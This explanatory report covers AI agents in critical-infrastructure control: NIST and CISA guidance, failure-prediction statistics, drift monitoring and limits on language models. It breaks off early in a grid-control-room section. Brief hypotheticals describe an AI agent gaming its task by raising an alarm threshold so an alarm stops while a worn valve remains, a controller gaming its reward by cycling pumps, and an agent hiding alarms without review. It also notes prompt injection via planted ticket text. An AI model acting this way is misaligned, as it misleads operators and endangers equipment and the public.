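# AI agents in critical infrastructure: explainability, auditability, scope limits and operator accountability

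## Infrastructure control, AI agents and the properties operators ask for

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport and communications. The organisations that run these systems, called operators, have automated them for decades with fixed rules and simple feedback loops. More recently, they have added artificial intelligence (AI) that forecasts demand, flags failing machines, recommends actions to staff and in some cases acts itself. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Before handing work to an agent, an operator needs grounds for trusting it, a way to notice if it strays from its task, and agreement on who is responsible for any harm.

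Failures in infrastructure control can have physical consequences. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, contrasts a faulty model at a bank, which may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with a faulty control system at a utility, which may cut off power or water.

### From the sensor to the business network

A water utility that has to keep a hilltop storage tank full, for example, measures the water level with a sensor in the tank. In the pumping station, a programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer, reads that measurement many times a second, compares it with a set-point (the level that staff want) and starts or stops the pump. The pump motor and the valves are actuators, devices that turn an electrical signal into movement. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many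 such stations every few seconds, raises alarms and passes on commands. Staff in the control room watch its screens, change set-points and decide what to do when something breaks. Further from the machinery, the business network handles billing, purchasing and email.

Engineers usually describe this arrangement with the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s. It sorts equipment into numbered levels by distance from the physical process. Levels 0 to 3 are operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, and the levels above are office IT. Many operators put a buffer network between OT and IT so that no office computer connects directly to a controller. Versions differ slightly in where they draw the lines. The model remains in wide use, as nine government agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and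 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), noted in their December 2025 guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

AI is now used at most of these levels. According to SecurityWeek, a trade news site, its uses in OT include maintenance prediction, recommendations to staff, workflow optimisation and threat detection. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* adds real-time load management, dashboards that extend SCADA and, recently, groups of AI agents that support decisions. The table places typical uses on these levels according to the equipment or data they work on.

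| Purdue level | What sits there | In the water example | Typical AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: physical process | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump, valves | Little AI, but every model above depends on these measurements |
| 1: local control | Programmable controllers, protective relays | The controller that starts the pump | Little AI outside robots and vehicles with their own onboard control |
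| 2: supervisory control | SCADA servers, screens, alarms | The alarm list for a group of stations | Anomaly detection, added dashboards, automatic set-point changes |
| 3: site operations | Control-room planning tools, archives of past readings | The pump schedule | Failure prediction, load management, recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business and enterprise | Billing, purchasing, email, cloud services | The maintenance budget | Language-model assistants, workflow optimisation |

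Speed explains part of this pattern. A protective relay has to detect a fault and trip a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second, whereas a language model commonly needs seconds to answer. Verification explains the rest, because control logic at Level 1 is often short enough for an engineer to check line by line, and operators are reluctant to replace it with something they can only test on a sample of inputs.

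The levels also give less protection than a diagram suggests. Water Online's *ICS Cybersecurity 101* describes how pumps, relays and controllers that once worked in isolation now exchange data with cloud dashboards, mobile tablets and vendors' service portals. The level an AI system's commands can reach therefore matters more than the level it runs on. An assistant on the office network with a password for the SCADA server can stop a pump, so an operator should treat it as a Level 2 system. Pendleton and colleagues see a precedent in the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on a cybersecurity problem they have struggled with ever since.

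### How far adoption has gone

There is no good public count of the operators that use AI agents. OpenMined says 80 percent of US infrastructure owners and operators are private, and few companies publish a list of the software in their control systems. In 2024 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described operators as seeking to integrate AI across their organisations. In December 2026 Pendleton and colleagues described sectors as increasingly reliant on AI for core operations and argued that adoption was outpacing safeguards. The change in wording is consistent with rapid adoption, but neither description measures it.

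Only one in five firms reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents in a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which RAND, a US research organisation, cites. Deloitte sells advice on AI, and its respondents were companies already using AI and expanding its use, rather than infrastructure operators in particular. The survey therefore cannot show how common agents are among water utilities or grid companies. It does suggest that most keen adopters have agents, or plans for them, before they have rules to govern them, and a small utility with a handful of IT staff is unlikely to be further along.

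### Predictive models, learned controllers and language-model agents

"AI" in an infrastructure setting covers systems that work in very different ways and fail in different ways.

A predictive model turns measurements into an estimate, such as a 12 percent chance that a bearing will fail within thirty days. A person or another program then decides what to do with the estimate. To build the model, developers collect past examples that include both the measurements (vibration, temperature, running hours) and the outcome (whether the bearing failed within thirty days). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its estimates as close as possible, on average, to the recorded outcomes. Developers can test the model fairly directly by holding back some of the examples from training and comparing its estimates with what happened.

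A reinforcement-learning controller chooses actions. At each step it observes the state of the plant, picks an action from a fixed menu and receives a reward, a number that engineers have defined in advance. Training searches for a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, with the highest expected total reward:

E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the hilltop tank, the state might be the water level, the hour and the electricity price. The action might be which pumps to run for the next ten minutes, and the reward might be the negative of the electricity bill, with a large penalty if the tank runs low. Anything the engineers leave out of the reward has no effect on training. If they forget that frequent starts wear out a motor, the policy may switch pumps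 on and off all day to follow the price and still earn a high reward.

An agent built on a language model has a much less fixed set of possible actions. The underlying model takes in text and produces likely continuations of it. Developers run the model in a loop with software that gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a final answer. The tools might search a manual, query the archive of readings, file a work order or change a setting. Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to deal with a recurring alarm at a pumping station. The agent might trace the fault to a worn valve and order a new one. If it can change the alarm settings, it might instead raise the threshold until the alarm stops, which would satisfy the request as worded but leave the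 worn valve in place until it fails.

This flexibility makes the agent useful for tasks that nobody has programmed in advance, but it also makes testing harder, because there is no fixed list of states and actions to test against. The same request can produce different steps on different days. The agent also receives instructions and data in the same form, so an attacker can redirect it by planting text in a document or a maintenance ticket.

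Under the definition above, a reinforcement-learning controller that acts without approval is also an AI agent, even though it cannot read or write text, but a language model that only answers staff questions is not.

### What changes when a system acts

When an AI system only advises, a person can catch its errors before they affect equipment. Staff will miss some, but if the system wrongly recommends shutting down a healthy pump, someone has the chance to check the pump first. When a system acts on its own, its errors affect equipment immediately, and it usually acts more often than an adviser makes recommendations. Suppose a model is wrong once in a thousand decisions. At one recommendation an hour, it makes about nine mistakes a year, and staff may catch most of them. At one action every five minutes, it makes about 105 mistakes a year, with nobody placed to catch them beforehand. If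 the operator installs the same controller at forty stations, a single flaw can appear at all forty in the same hour.

Testing also gets harder. Past records show only the results of the actions staff took, not what different actions would have caused. A developer can check a failure predictor against these records, but has to test a new controller in a simulator or cautiously on the live plant, and a simulator reproduces only the behaviour its builders understood. A running controller also affects its own inputs. For example, a pump scheduler that keeps the tank fuller than staff ever did will soon work in conditions its training data barely covered.

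For these reasons, a system that acts needs controls that a purely advisory one can often do without. The operator has to define the scope, meaning the authorised tasks, data, tools and physical actions. It also needs a tested fallback to conventional automation or manual control, and independent protection that works whatever the AI does, such as a float switch that cuts the pump before the tank overflows. Requiring a person to approve each action before it happens is a middle option between advising and acting. Its value depends on whether the person has the time and information to refuse, and a controller who accepts every recommendation within two seconds is in practice letting the system act on its own.

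### The properties behind "trustworthy"

Operators, vendors and regulators use overlapping terms for the properties they want from these systems. The most widely used list comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: it works correctly and consistently, avoids endangering people, withstands attacks and recovers from failures, is transparent and has someone accountable for it, produces outputs that people can understand, protects privacy, and treats people fairly by managing harmful bias. NIST adds that developers have to balance these characteristics against one another. For the control of physical equipment, six narrower properties matter most.

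Accuracy is how close a system's outputs are to the truth. If a grid operator's model forecasts evening demand of 41 gigawatts and consumers draw 40, the forecast is off by 2.5 percent. Reliability means performing as required for a stated period under stated conditions. The same model could be accurate across the year but unreliable if its errors triple in the coldest week, when the operator has the least spare capacity. Conversely, a pressure gauge that reads two bar too high every day is consistent but inaccurate.

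Security is the ability to withstand deliberate interference with a system's data, model, software or outputs. At a water treatment works, an attacker who can falsify the chlorine readings can make a dosing model recommend a dangerous dose without altering the model itself. Accuracy tests on clean data would not reveal this weakness.

Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system produced a particular output. A grid controller who receives advice to redirect power away from a line can act on it with more confidence if the tool gives the reason, for example that the line would overload if a neighbouring line failed. Transparency is openness about the system as a whole, including how its makers built it, what data they used and how the operator runs it. If a vendor discloses that it trained its failure-prediction model only on data from gas turbines, the owner of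 a hydroelectric dam knows to be wary of the model.

Auditability is the degree to which someone else can later reconstruct and check what a system did, on what information and under whose authority. For a railway signalling tool, this would require a time-stamped record of the inputs, the software version, the recommendation, who accepted it and the command sent to the track.

A system can have one of these properties without any of the others. For example, a neural network that adjusts voltage at a substation might log everything. After a blackout, investigators could load the saved version of the network, feed in the saved readings and reproduce the exact command that caused the blackout. They would know what happened and when, but not why, because the reason is spread across millions of numerical weights and no engineer can read it from them.

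The reverse case may be more dangerous, because a plausible explanation feels like understanding. For example, a language-model assistant might tell maintenance staff that a pump is vibrating because of bearing wear, cite the right page of the manual and describe the mechanism correctly, when the real cause is a loose sensor. A language model produces both its answer and its explanation by generating likely text, and the explanation need not match the computation that led to the answer. If the assistant shows its reasoning on a screen but doesn't store it, nobody can audit the explanation afterwards.

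Determinism causes similar confusion. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, which makes replay possible and testing more meaningful. The voltage network in the example above can be deterministic and still be wrong or opaque. Language-model agents often vary from run to run, so an investigator cannot count on reproducing what an agent did. The operator therefore has to save the agent's outputs and tool requests as it runs.

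### NIST's framework and the April 2026 concept note

NIST's list of characteristics comes from its *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary document that many organisations use as a starting point. NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after public drafts and workshops. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and assign responsibility), map (describe the system and its setting), measure (test and monitor it) and manage (act on the findings). NIST also writes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector, and published one for generative AI in July 2024. The framework is now under revision. A notice added to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) records that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion,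 and climate change, among other changes, but these subjects are not central to controlling equipment such as pumps.

On 7 April 2026 NIST announced a profile for critical infrastructure in a short concept note (Sheh and Stanley, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*). The profile would first direct operators to risk-management practices suited to the AI they are considering. It would then help them state their trustworthiness requirements in a form that their own teams, developers and others along the supply chain can act on. The second aim addresses a gap, because utilities rarely build their own models and vendors cannot design for requirements that a utility has never written down.

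Sheh and Stanley regard four demands as especially stringent in this sector: deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Graceful degradation means a system loses performance gradually as conditions worsen. For example, a pump scheduler that loses its price feed could keep filling the tank at a higher cost. Fail-safe operation means a failed system leaves the equipment in a safe state. They also call for resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life and for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. They want the profile to allow for old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources.

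Their examples include a diagnostic assistant that uses an AI bill of materials, an inventory of a system's components, to give traceable and auditable reasons for its recommendations. Another is a plant-monitoring system that watches for changes that take the plant outside the conditions in which the model was verified. There are also robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, optimisers that report their own degradation to human supervisors, and AI agents that respond to cyberattacks within tested guardrails. This last example is hard to reconcile with the demand for deterministic behaviour if the agent runs on a language model, whose output can vary. One way to do so, similar to the robots' fail-safe controllers, is to let the AI's output vary but have a simple deterministic program block any command outside an approved range.

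NIST does not present the note as a specification, and it lacks the detail of one. It contains no error rates, no retention periods for logs and no rule on who must sign off a system. In much of it, NIST invites contributions on current uses, governance problems peculiar to OT, existing policies that need reinterpretation, and points on which people in the field find the guidance confusing or contradictory. NIST has set up a mailing list and a community of interest to collect these contributions, according to its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*.

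NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, still points readers to the concept note. The page's new name comes from an executive order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, so an operator reading newer NIST documents can take SI to mean AI.

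Related work has moved faster. NIST has closed public comments on a draft that applies its cybersecurity framework to AI and is reviewing them. It had held three working sessions in April and May, according to its *Cyber SI Profile*. On 2 November, NIST published a report on a May workshop about AI incidents that more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and a clearer division of responsibilities between model developers, deploying organisations and users among the remaining tasks. A week later, NIST released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which is open for comment until 18 December.

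An operator that signs a contract with an AI vendor this winter can therefore take good terminology from NIST but has to supply the numbers itself. For the pump scheduler, those would include the largest acceptable forecast error in a cold week, the number of seconds between a lost signal and the return to the fixed schedule, and the number of years the vendor must keep each model version.

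## Predicting generator failures: accuracy, false alarms and drift

Failure prediction is among the lower-risk uses of AI in a plant, because the model's output is only advisory and people decide when to open a machine. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) distinguishes predictive maintenance from two older approaches. Reactive maintenance repairs equipment after it fails. Preventive maintenance services equipment at fixed intervals, which avoids many breakdowns but discards parts that are still usable. Predictive maintenance uses live measurements to estimate a machine's condition, so crews intervene only when necessary.

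The December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight other national agencies describes a fictional operator that is losing time and money to industrial generator failures. The operator considers an AI system that would detect potential failures 30 days ahead. The targets are 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, which combines a machine's availability, speed and quality of output. The system must log every access to the collected data and keep data collection below 80 percent of network bandwidth. False alarms must be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them.

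The agencies do not quantify "rare". The only risk they list for the project is that the operator might replace equipment too early. They leave out the risk that the model will miss a failure. A model that misses failures may be worse than no model if staff have stopped looking for faults on machines it classifies as healthy.

### Read-only access and the audit trail

In a later example, CISA and its partners describe how to supervise a predictive-maintenance system that has read-only access to OT data, so it cannot change a set-point or send a command. They also recommend that the OT network push data out, so that the AI system doesn't need a standing connection into it. For the generators, a server in the control network might copy temperatures, vibration and load to a buffer network every few minutes. The model would collect its data from the buffer, and a firewall would block any connection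 into the control network that started outside it. An attacker who took over the model could falsify its advice but could not reach the generators through it.

Predictions affect the generators only when people act on them. If the model predicts that generator 47 will probably fail within 30 days, a maintenance planner enters the recommendation in the same change-management process as any other proposal to take a machine out of service. A wrong prediction can still lead a crew to dismantle a healthy generator, but it cannot trip a breaker, so the operator does not need the enforced limits that a live controller requires.

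The agencies suggest checking the model's predicted downtime for statistical outliers. If the model normally forecasts about 50 hours of downtime a week across the fleet and then forecasts 400, someone should examine the sensor feed before ordering parts. The agencies also want an audit trail that records the time and the system's inputs and outputs, under an identity clearly distinct from any member of staff or other machine.

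An auditor would need the model version, the alarm threshold, the planner's decision and what mechanics found when they opened the generator. The mechanics' findings deserve particular care because they are often the only evidence of whether a prediction was right.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose the operator has 200 generators, and an average of two (1 percent) fail in a 30-day window. The model flags 90 percent of the generators that will fail (its sensitivity) and 5 percent of those that will not (its false-positive rate). On average, it flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 failing generators and 0.05 × 198 = 9.9 healthy ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are true.

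The model's accuracy does not show this. On average, it classifies 189.9 of the 200 generators correctly, or 95 percent. A program that never raised an alarm would miss every failure but still classify 198 generators correctly, or 99 percent.

| Averages per 30-day window | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Share of alarms that are true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 5% false positives | 1.8 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 15% | 95.0% |
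| Model with 0.5% false positives | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 65% | 99.4% |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 0 | 2 | none raised | 99.0% |

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are true the precision. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula:

precision = (*p* × TPR) / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

Here *p* is the share of machines that fail, TPR is the sensitivity and FPR is the false-positive rate. If *p* is 1 percent and TPR is 90 percent, FPR must be below about 0.9 percent for more than half the alarms to be true. For this reason, CISA and its partners ask operators to compare expected false positives with the base rate of true positives.

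When faults are rare, even a detector that catches nearly all of them can raise mostly false alarms. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a detector tested on simulated jet engines. On one part of the benchmark, it caught 98 percent of anomalies and raised false alarms in only 3.4 percent of healthy periods. But anomalies made up just 0.8 percent of the data, so only about 20 percent of its alarms were real. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in industrial practice, fewer than 20 percent of alarms from existing condition-monitoring systems are informative.

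The operator could reduce false alarms by raising the model's alarm threshold, but the model would then miss more failures. A second check on each flagged machine may reduce false alarms while missing fewer failures. The agencies suggest training staff to test AI output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses. Suppose a technician with a handheld vibration meter confirms 95 percent of the real faults and mistakenly confirms 10 percent of the false alarms. The 1.8 true alarms become 1.71 and the 9.9 false ones become 0.99, which is nearly as good as the result from the better model in the table. This works only if the meter and the model make unrelated mistakes. If a loose mounting makes a healthy generator shake, both may well indicate a fault.

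### The cost of a false alarm

A model can save money even if most of its alarms are false. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) puts representative costs for computer-controlled machine tools at $25,000 for a missed failure, $5,000 for a predicted failure and $500 for a false alarm. If the same costs applied to the 200 generators, two unpredicted failures would cost $50,000 per window. With the weaker model in the table, the operator would pay an average of $9,000 for predicted failures, $5,000 for missed ones and $4,950 for false alarms, about $19,000 in all. The saving disappears once a false alarm costs more than about $3,600. Inspecting a large generator may well cost more than that if it has to stop running, although an unexpected failure would also cost more.

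These calculations leave out the effect on staff. *Alarm fatigue* means that people respond less to alarms after too many of them, or too many false ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf" pattern, in which frequent false alarms lower trust and people respond more slowly or less often. A planner who inspects five generators flagged by the weaker model has a 43 percent chance of finding all five healthy, compared with 0.6 percent for the better model.

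The experimental evidence on how false alarms affect compliance is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* found that drivers ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable, and it cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed similar as false-alarm rates varied. Drivers have seconds to respond, whereas a maintenance planner has days and can order a cheap inspection before an expensive repair. The planner may therefore tolerate more false alarms than a driver, but driving experiments cannot show how many.

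The number of alarms is a separate problem from their credibility. An industry guideline for control rooms recommends an average of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal operation, and Reising and Montgomery (2005) concluded from a study of 37 operator consoles that plants could achieve this. That limit allows more than 4,000 alarms in 30 days, so a dozen from the generator model in that time would add little. By contrast, operators were overloaded before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, after staff had failed for hours to notice a vessel filling with liquid.

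### Changes in the inputs, the failures and the model

The figures in the table hold only while the model performs as it did in testing. Drift can begin with a change in the model's inputs. For example, if the grid operator starts using the generators to balance solar power, they may start and stop every day instead of running steadily. The model will then receive temperature patterns that its training data barely covered, and the rules it learned may or may not still work.

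The relation between inputs and failures can also change while the inputs still resemble past data. Suppose the maintenance department switches to a cheaper lubricant. A vibration level that used to be harmless may now precede a bearing failure by two weeks, but the model still classifies it as harmless. Researchers call a change in this relation concept drift, and a change in the inputs alone data drift or covariate drift.

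Finally, someone may have changed the model, for example by retraining it or installing a vendor's update, so that its predictions differ even though the generators are the same.

The audit trail helps engineers distinguish changes in the model from changes in its inputs. They can feed last month's saved inputs into the model running today. If the model is deterministic and its outputs differ from those on file, the model or its surrounding software has changed. If the outputs match, the engineers can compare recent inputs with the training data. They should also check for broken sensors. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) treats corrupted data as a separate case because retraining on it would train the model on false information.

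The hardest drift to detect is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that a monitor without records of actual outcomes can detect changes in the inputs but not in this relation. It also cites a case involving deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for changed inputs gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough data, a test will detect differences far too small to affect a maintenance decision.

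### Three-sigma and moving-average charts

The statistical check on outputs can be a control chart, which Walter Shewhart introduced in 1924 for manufacturing. An engineer takes a period when the system was working well and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ (the typical spread) of some number, such as the fleet's average predicted downtime each day. The simplest chart raises a signal when a new value *x* falls outside

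μ ± 3σ

If daily values vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a control chart that flags values more than three standard deviations from the mean gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. The chart detects a large jump quickly but a small lasting change slowly, because it tests each day's value separately.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) carries some of the past forward. Each day *t*, the engineer calculates

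*z*ₜ = λ*x*ₜ + (1 − λ)*z*ₜ₋₁

starting from *z*₀ = μ. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest value. With λ = 0.2, today's value counts for 20 percent, yesterday's for 16 percent and the day before's for 12.8 percent. The chart raises a signal when *z*ₜ falls outside

μ ± *L*σ √( [λ / (2 − λ)] × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] )

where *L* is a constant near 3 that sets how often false signals occur. The last bracket makes the limits narrower at the start, and it soon approaches 1.

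For a daily value with a mean of 50 hours and a standard deviation of 5, the three-sigma limits are 35 and 65. If the true mean rises by one standard deviation to 55, only about one daily value in 44 exceeds 65. With λ = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, the EWMA limits settle at about 45.1 and 54.9. The moving average climbs towards 55, and day-to-day variation usually carries it over the upper limit within two weeks. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives the average number of observations before each chart signals.

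| Shift in the mean | Three-sigma chart | EWMA, λ = 0.4 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false signal) | 370 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 58 | 40 |
| 1σ | 43.9 | 12.7 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The λ = 0.4 column allows the fairest comparison because that chart has the same false-signal rate as the three-sigma chart. It detects a one-sigma shift more than three times as fast. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, found a similar gap when they set both charts to one false signal per 500 observations. The three-sigma chart took an average of 54.6 observations to detect the shift, and the EWMA chart took 10.9. With one value a day, the three-sigma chart would on average take longer to detect the shift than the 30 days of warning the model is supposed to provide.

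These run lengths assume independent observations, but daily failure predictions are correlated. Today's and yesterday's 30-day forecasts cover 29 of the same days and use many of the same readings. This correlation can make an EWMA chart give false signals much more often than the table indicates. An engineer could plot one value a week, or set the limits by replaying the chart over a year of records from a healthy generator.

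Even a correct signal shows only that the predictions have changed. A heatwave may have put more generators at risk, in which case the model is working correctly. If a new lubricant has made ordinary vibration dangerous, the predictions may not change, in which case neither chart will signal the problem.

### Late and missing failure records

To confirm that the model has become less accurate, the operator has to compare its predictions with what happened, and cannot mark a 30-day prediction as wrong until the 30 days have passed. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows the effect of such delays on a simulated mental-health classifier. The classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while monitors without outcome records gave no reliable warning. A monitor that received outcomes immediately reacted soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay, it reacted several steps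 later. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health, it did not react before the simulation ended.

Generator failures are also scarce, at about six a quarter in the fleet of 200. If the model's sensitivity is still 90 percent, it has an 11 percent chance of missing two or more of the six. If its sensitivity has dropped to 70 percent, the chance is 58 percent. Two misses in a quarter are therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of drift, and a quarter with one miss or none is only weak evidence that sensitivity has held. Progress against the operator's business targets is hard to measure for the same reason. A fleet that averages 24 failures a year will vary by about five in either direction by chance, so a real 25 percent reduction, or six fewer failures, would be hard to tell from a lucky year.

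Successful maintenance also removes evidence of whether an alarm was correct. If a model flags a generator and a crew replaces the bearing, the generator keeps running, as it would have if the alarm had been false. *System-Level Predictive Maintenance* (2020) describes this as maintenance "censoring" future failures. How analysts count these cases affects the model's score. *A two-level machine learning framework for predictive maintenance* (2022) counts every alarm on a preventively replaced machine as false. Under that rule, if staff always replaced flagged machines before they failed, all of the model's alarms would count as false, including the correct ones.

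According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late records make the performance estimate out of date but not biased, provided the delay is unrelated to the model or the outcome. The estimate becomes biased when the model's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Medicine has the same problem, because doctors treat patients whom a model marks as high-risk and so prevent some of the predicted events. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that monitoring can still be valid under certain conditions, one of which is that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics are otherwise comparable. The equivalent for generators would be flagged machines that crews left alone for reasons unrelated to the machines' condition, such as a staff shortage that week.

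Few operators would leave a suspect generator running to test a model's prediction. They can instead examine every part that a crew removes and record its wear, cracks or remaining life. A badly worn bearing is good evidence that the alarm was true, even though the generator never failed. Missed failures are easier to find because the generator breaks down.

### Drift at a coal-fired power station

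Ashraf, Ansar and colleagues (2026), in *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model*, studied drift in operating records from a 660-megawatt coal-fired power plant. They trained two neural networks to use eight temperature and oxygen readings to predict the pressure drop of exhaust gas across the air preheater, a heat exchanger that warms incoming air. After training on January data, both networks explained about 98 percent of the variation in test data.

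The researchers then replayed further records from January and April as if the networks were in service. They counted a network as failed once its average daily error exceeded twice its test error three times in a row. The networks did well in January, but both failed between 7 and 10 April. All the inputs the researchers tested had shifted since January, and so had the correlations between them.

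The cause of the failure is uncertain. The January data were ten-minute averages and the April data were eight-minute averages, and the researchers accept that this change may have contributed. A plant could therefore cause drift by changing how it stores data, even without changing the boiler.

Retraining largely restored accuracy, with errors of about 0.040 and 0.038 for the best updated networks, compared with 0.038 originally. The best retraining method is less clear. For the network trained on five-day batches, the researchers favour an ensemble, but its reported error of 0.056 is higher than the 0.040 from retraining only the last layer. They also ranked the inputs by their influence on the predictions. The order of the most important inputs hardly changed after the update, so an unchanged explanation is poor evidence that a model still works.

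The pressure drop is easy to monitor because a sensor measures its true value within minutes. A failure predictor has no such sensor, so the generator operator could not simply copy the three-day rule.

*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports drift over a longer period in an anomaly detector tested on an industrial testbed. After training on data from 2015, the detector raised three to four false alarms an hour on data from 2017. Recalibrating it with the newer data did not solve the problem, and retraining was the most reliable remedy.

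### Thresholds for fallback

CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds at which OT reverts to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits, but they don't specify values. For the generators, the fallback would be the fixed maintenance schedule plus conventional vibration and temperature alarms.

Several thresholds would serve the operator better than one, since evidence of trouble arrives at different speeds. If a generator's readings are more than a day old or physically impossible, the operator might immediately ignore the model's advice for that machine and return it to the fixed schedule. After an EWMA signal across the fleet, engineers might keep the model running but check its inputs and confirm each alarm by hand. The operator might suspend the model altogether after two missed failures in a quarter, or if inspections confirm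 fewer than three of the last twenty alarms. It would have to choose these numbers based on its own costs and test them against past records. For example, the weaker model in the table would have fewer than three confirmed alarms in twenty about 40 percent of the time, even when working as designed.

The operator also needs a rule for when to resume using a suspended model. If it resumes as soon as one measurement improves, it may end up switching the model on and off every few days, so it could first require a full month of satisfactory predictions while the model runs in the background. The fallback also has to remain usable. An operator that trusts the model may extend its service intervals from one year to two, and on the day it suspends the model, many generators will be overdue under the old schedule. The agencies add that staff can lose manual skills they no longer practise.

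Sadeghian and colleagues argue that a system should choose between retraining, alerting a person and returning to the previous version, rather than retrain at every signal. Under their rules, a system retrains only when it has detected drift, has enough recent outcomes to learn from and has measured a decline in accuracy. If it detects drift without the other two conditions, it alerts someone and keeps the current model. A new model first handles a small part of the work, and the system restores the old one if the new one does worse. *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting* also favours confirming that a drift signal persists before retraining.

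The test results for these rules are mixed. Sadeghian and colleagues compared them with six alternatives on 13 data streams, none of them about generators. When the scoring gave retraining little weight, policies that retrained often did better. At higher weights, the rules beat three common policies on four of the streams, each within a limited range of weights. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and with it the return to the old model, improved the overall score on 11 of 13 streams. But the scoring treated all errors equally, and a missed generator failure costs far more than a needless inspection. An operator with six failures a quarter also has few outcomes to retrain on, so caution is easier to justify than on a stream with thousands of outcomes a day. The experiments did not test a case with so few outcomes.

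### Language models and safety decisions

CISA and its partners are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reason is that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own. A language model can invent a plausible but false reading or explanation, which could lead staff to damage equipment or run it unsafely. The agencies also cite the models' built-in randomness and their opacity, which makes decisions hard to audit. They consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for OT.

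Better models would weaken the argument from reliability, and the words "almost certainly" allow for exceptions. Decisions would still be hard to audit even if errors became rare.

The limit seems to have drawn little open disagreement. A commentary in CyberScoop endorses it and gives the example of a generative model that misreads unusual sensor data at a water treatment plant. In Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology*, the OT engineer Sam Maesschalck warns more broadly that adding AI to OT before fixing poor data feeds and incomplete equipment inventories could undermine both security and efficiency.

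People who handle alarms make the case for using language models near these decisions. Löwenmark and colleagues built a prototype in which language-model agents search past fault notes, work orders and sensor recordings to help analysts sort alarms and find similar cases. An experienced analyst helped evaluate it, and preliminary results suggested that it gave useful support. This use fits within the agencies' limit as long as the analyst still decides. If the agent hides alarms it classifies as false and nobody reviews them, it has in effect decided that those machines are safe to run. An operator can keep most of the benefit by letting the agent rank and annotate alarms but not delete them.

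## AI assistants in power-grid control rooms: explaining a recommendation

Staff in a power-grid control room may have only minutes to check an AI system's advice, whereas a maintenance planner has days. Control-room staff supervise the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity between regions. A line that carries more current than its rating heats up, expands and sags. If staff don't reduce the load in time, protective relays disconnect the line, and its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too.

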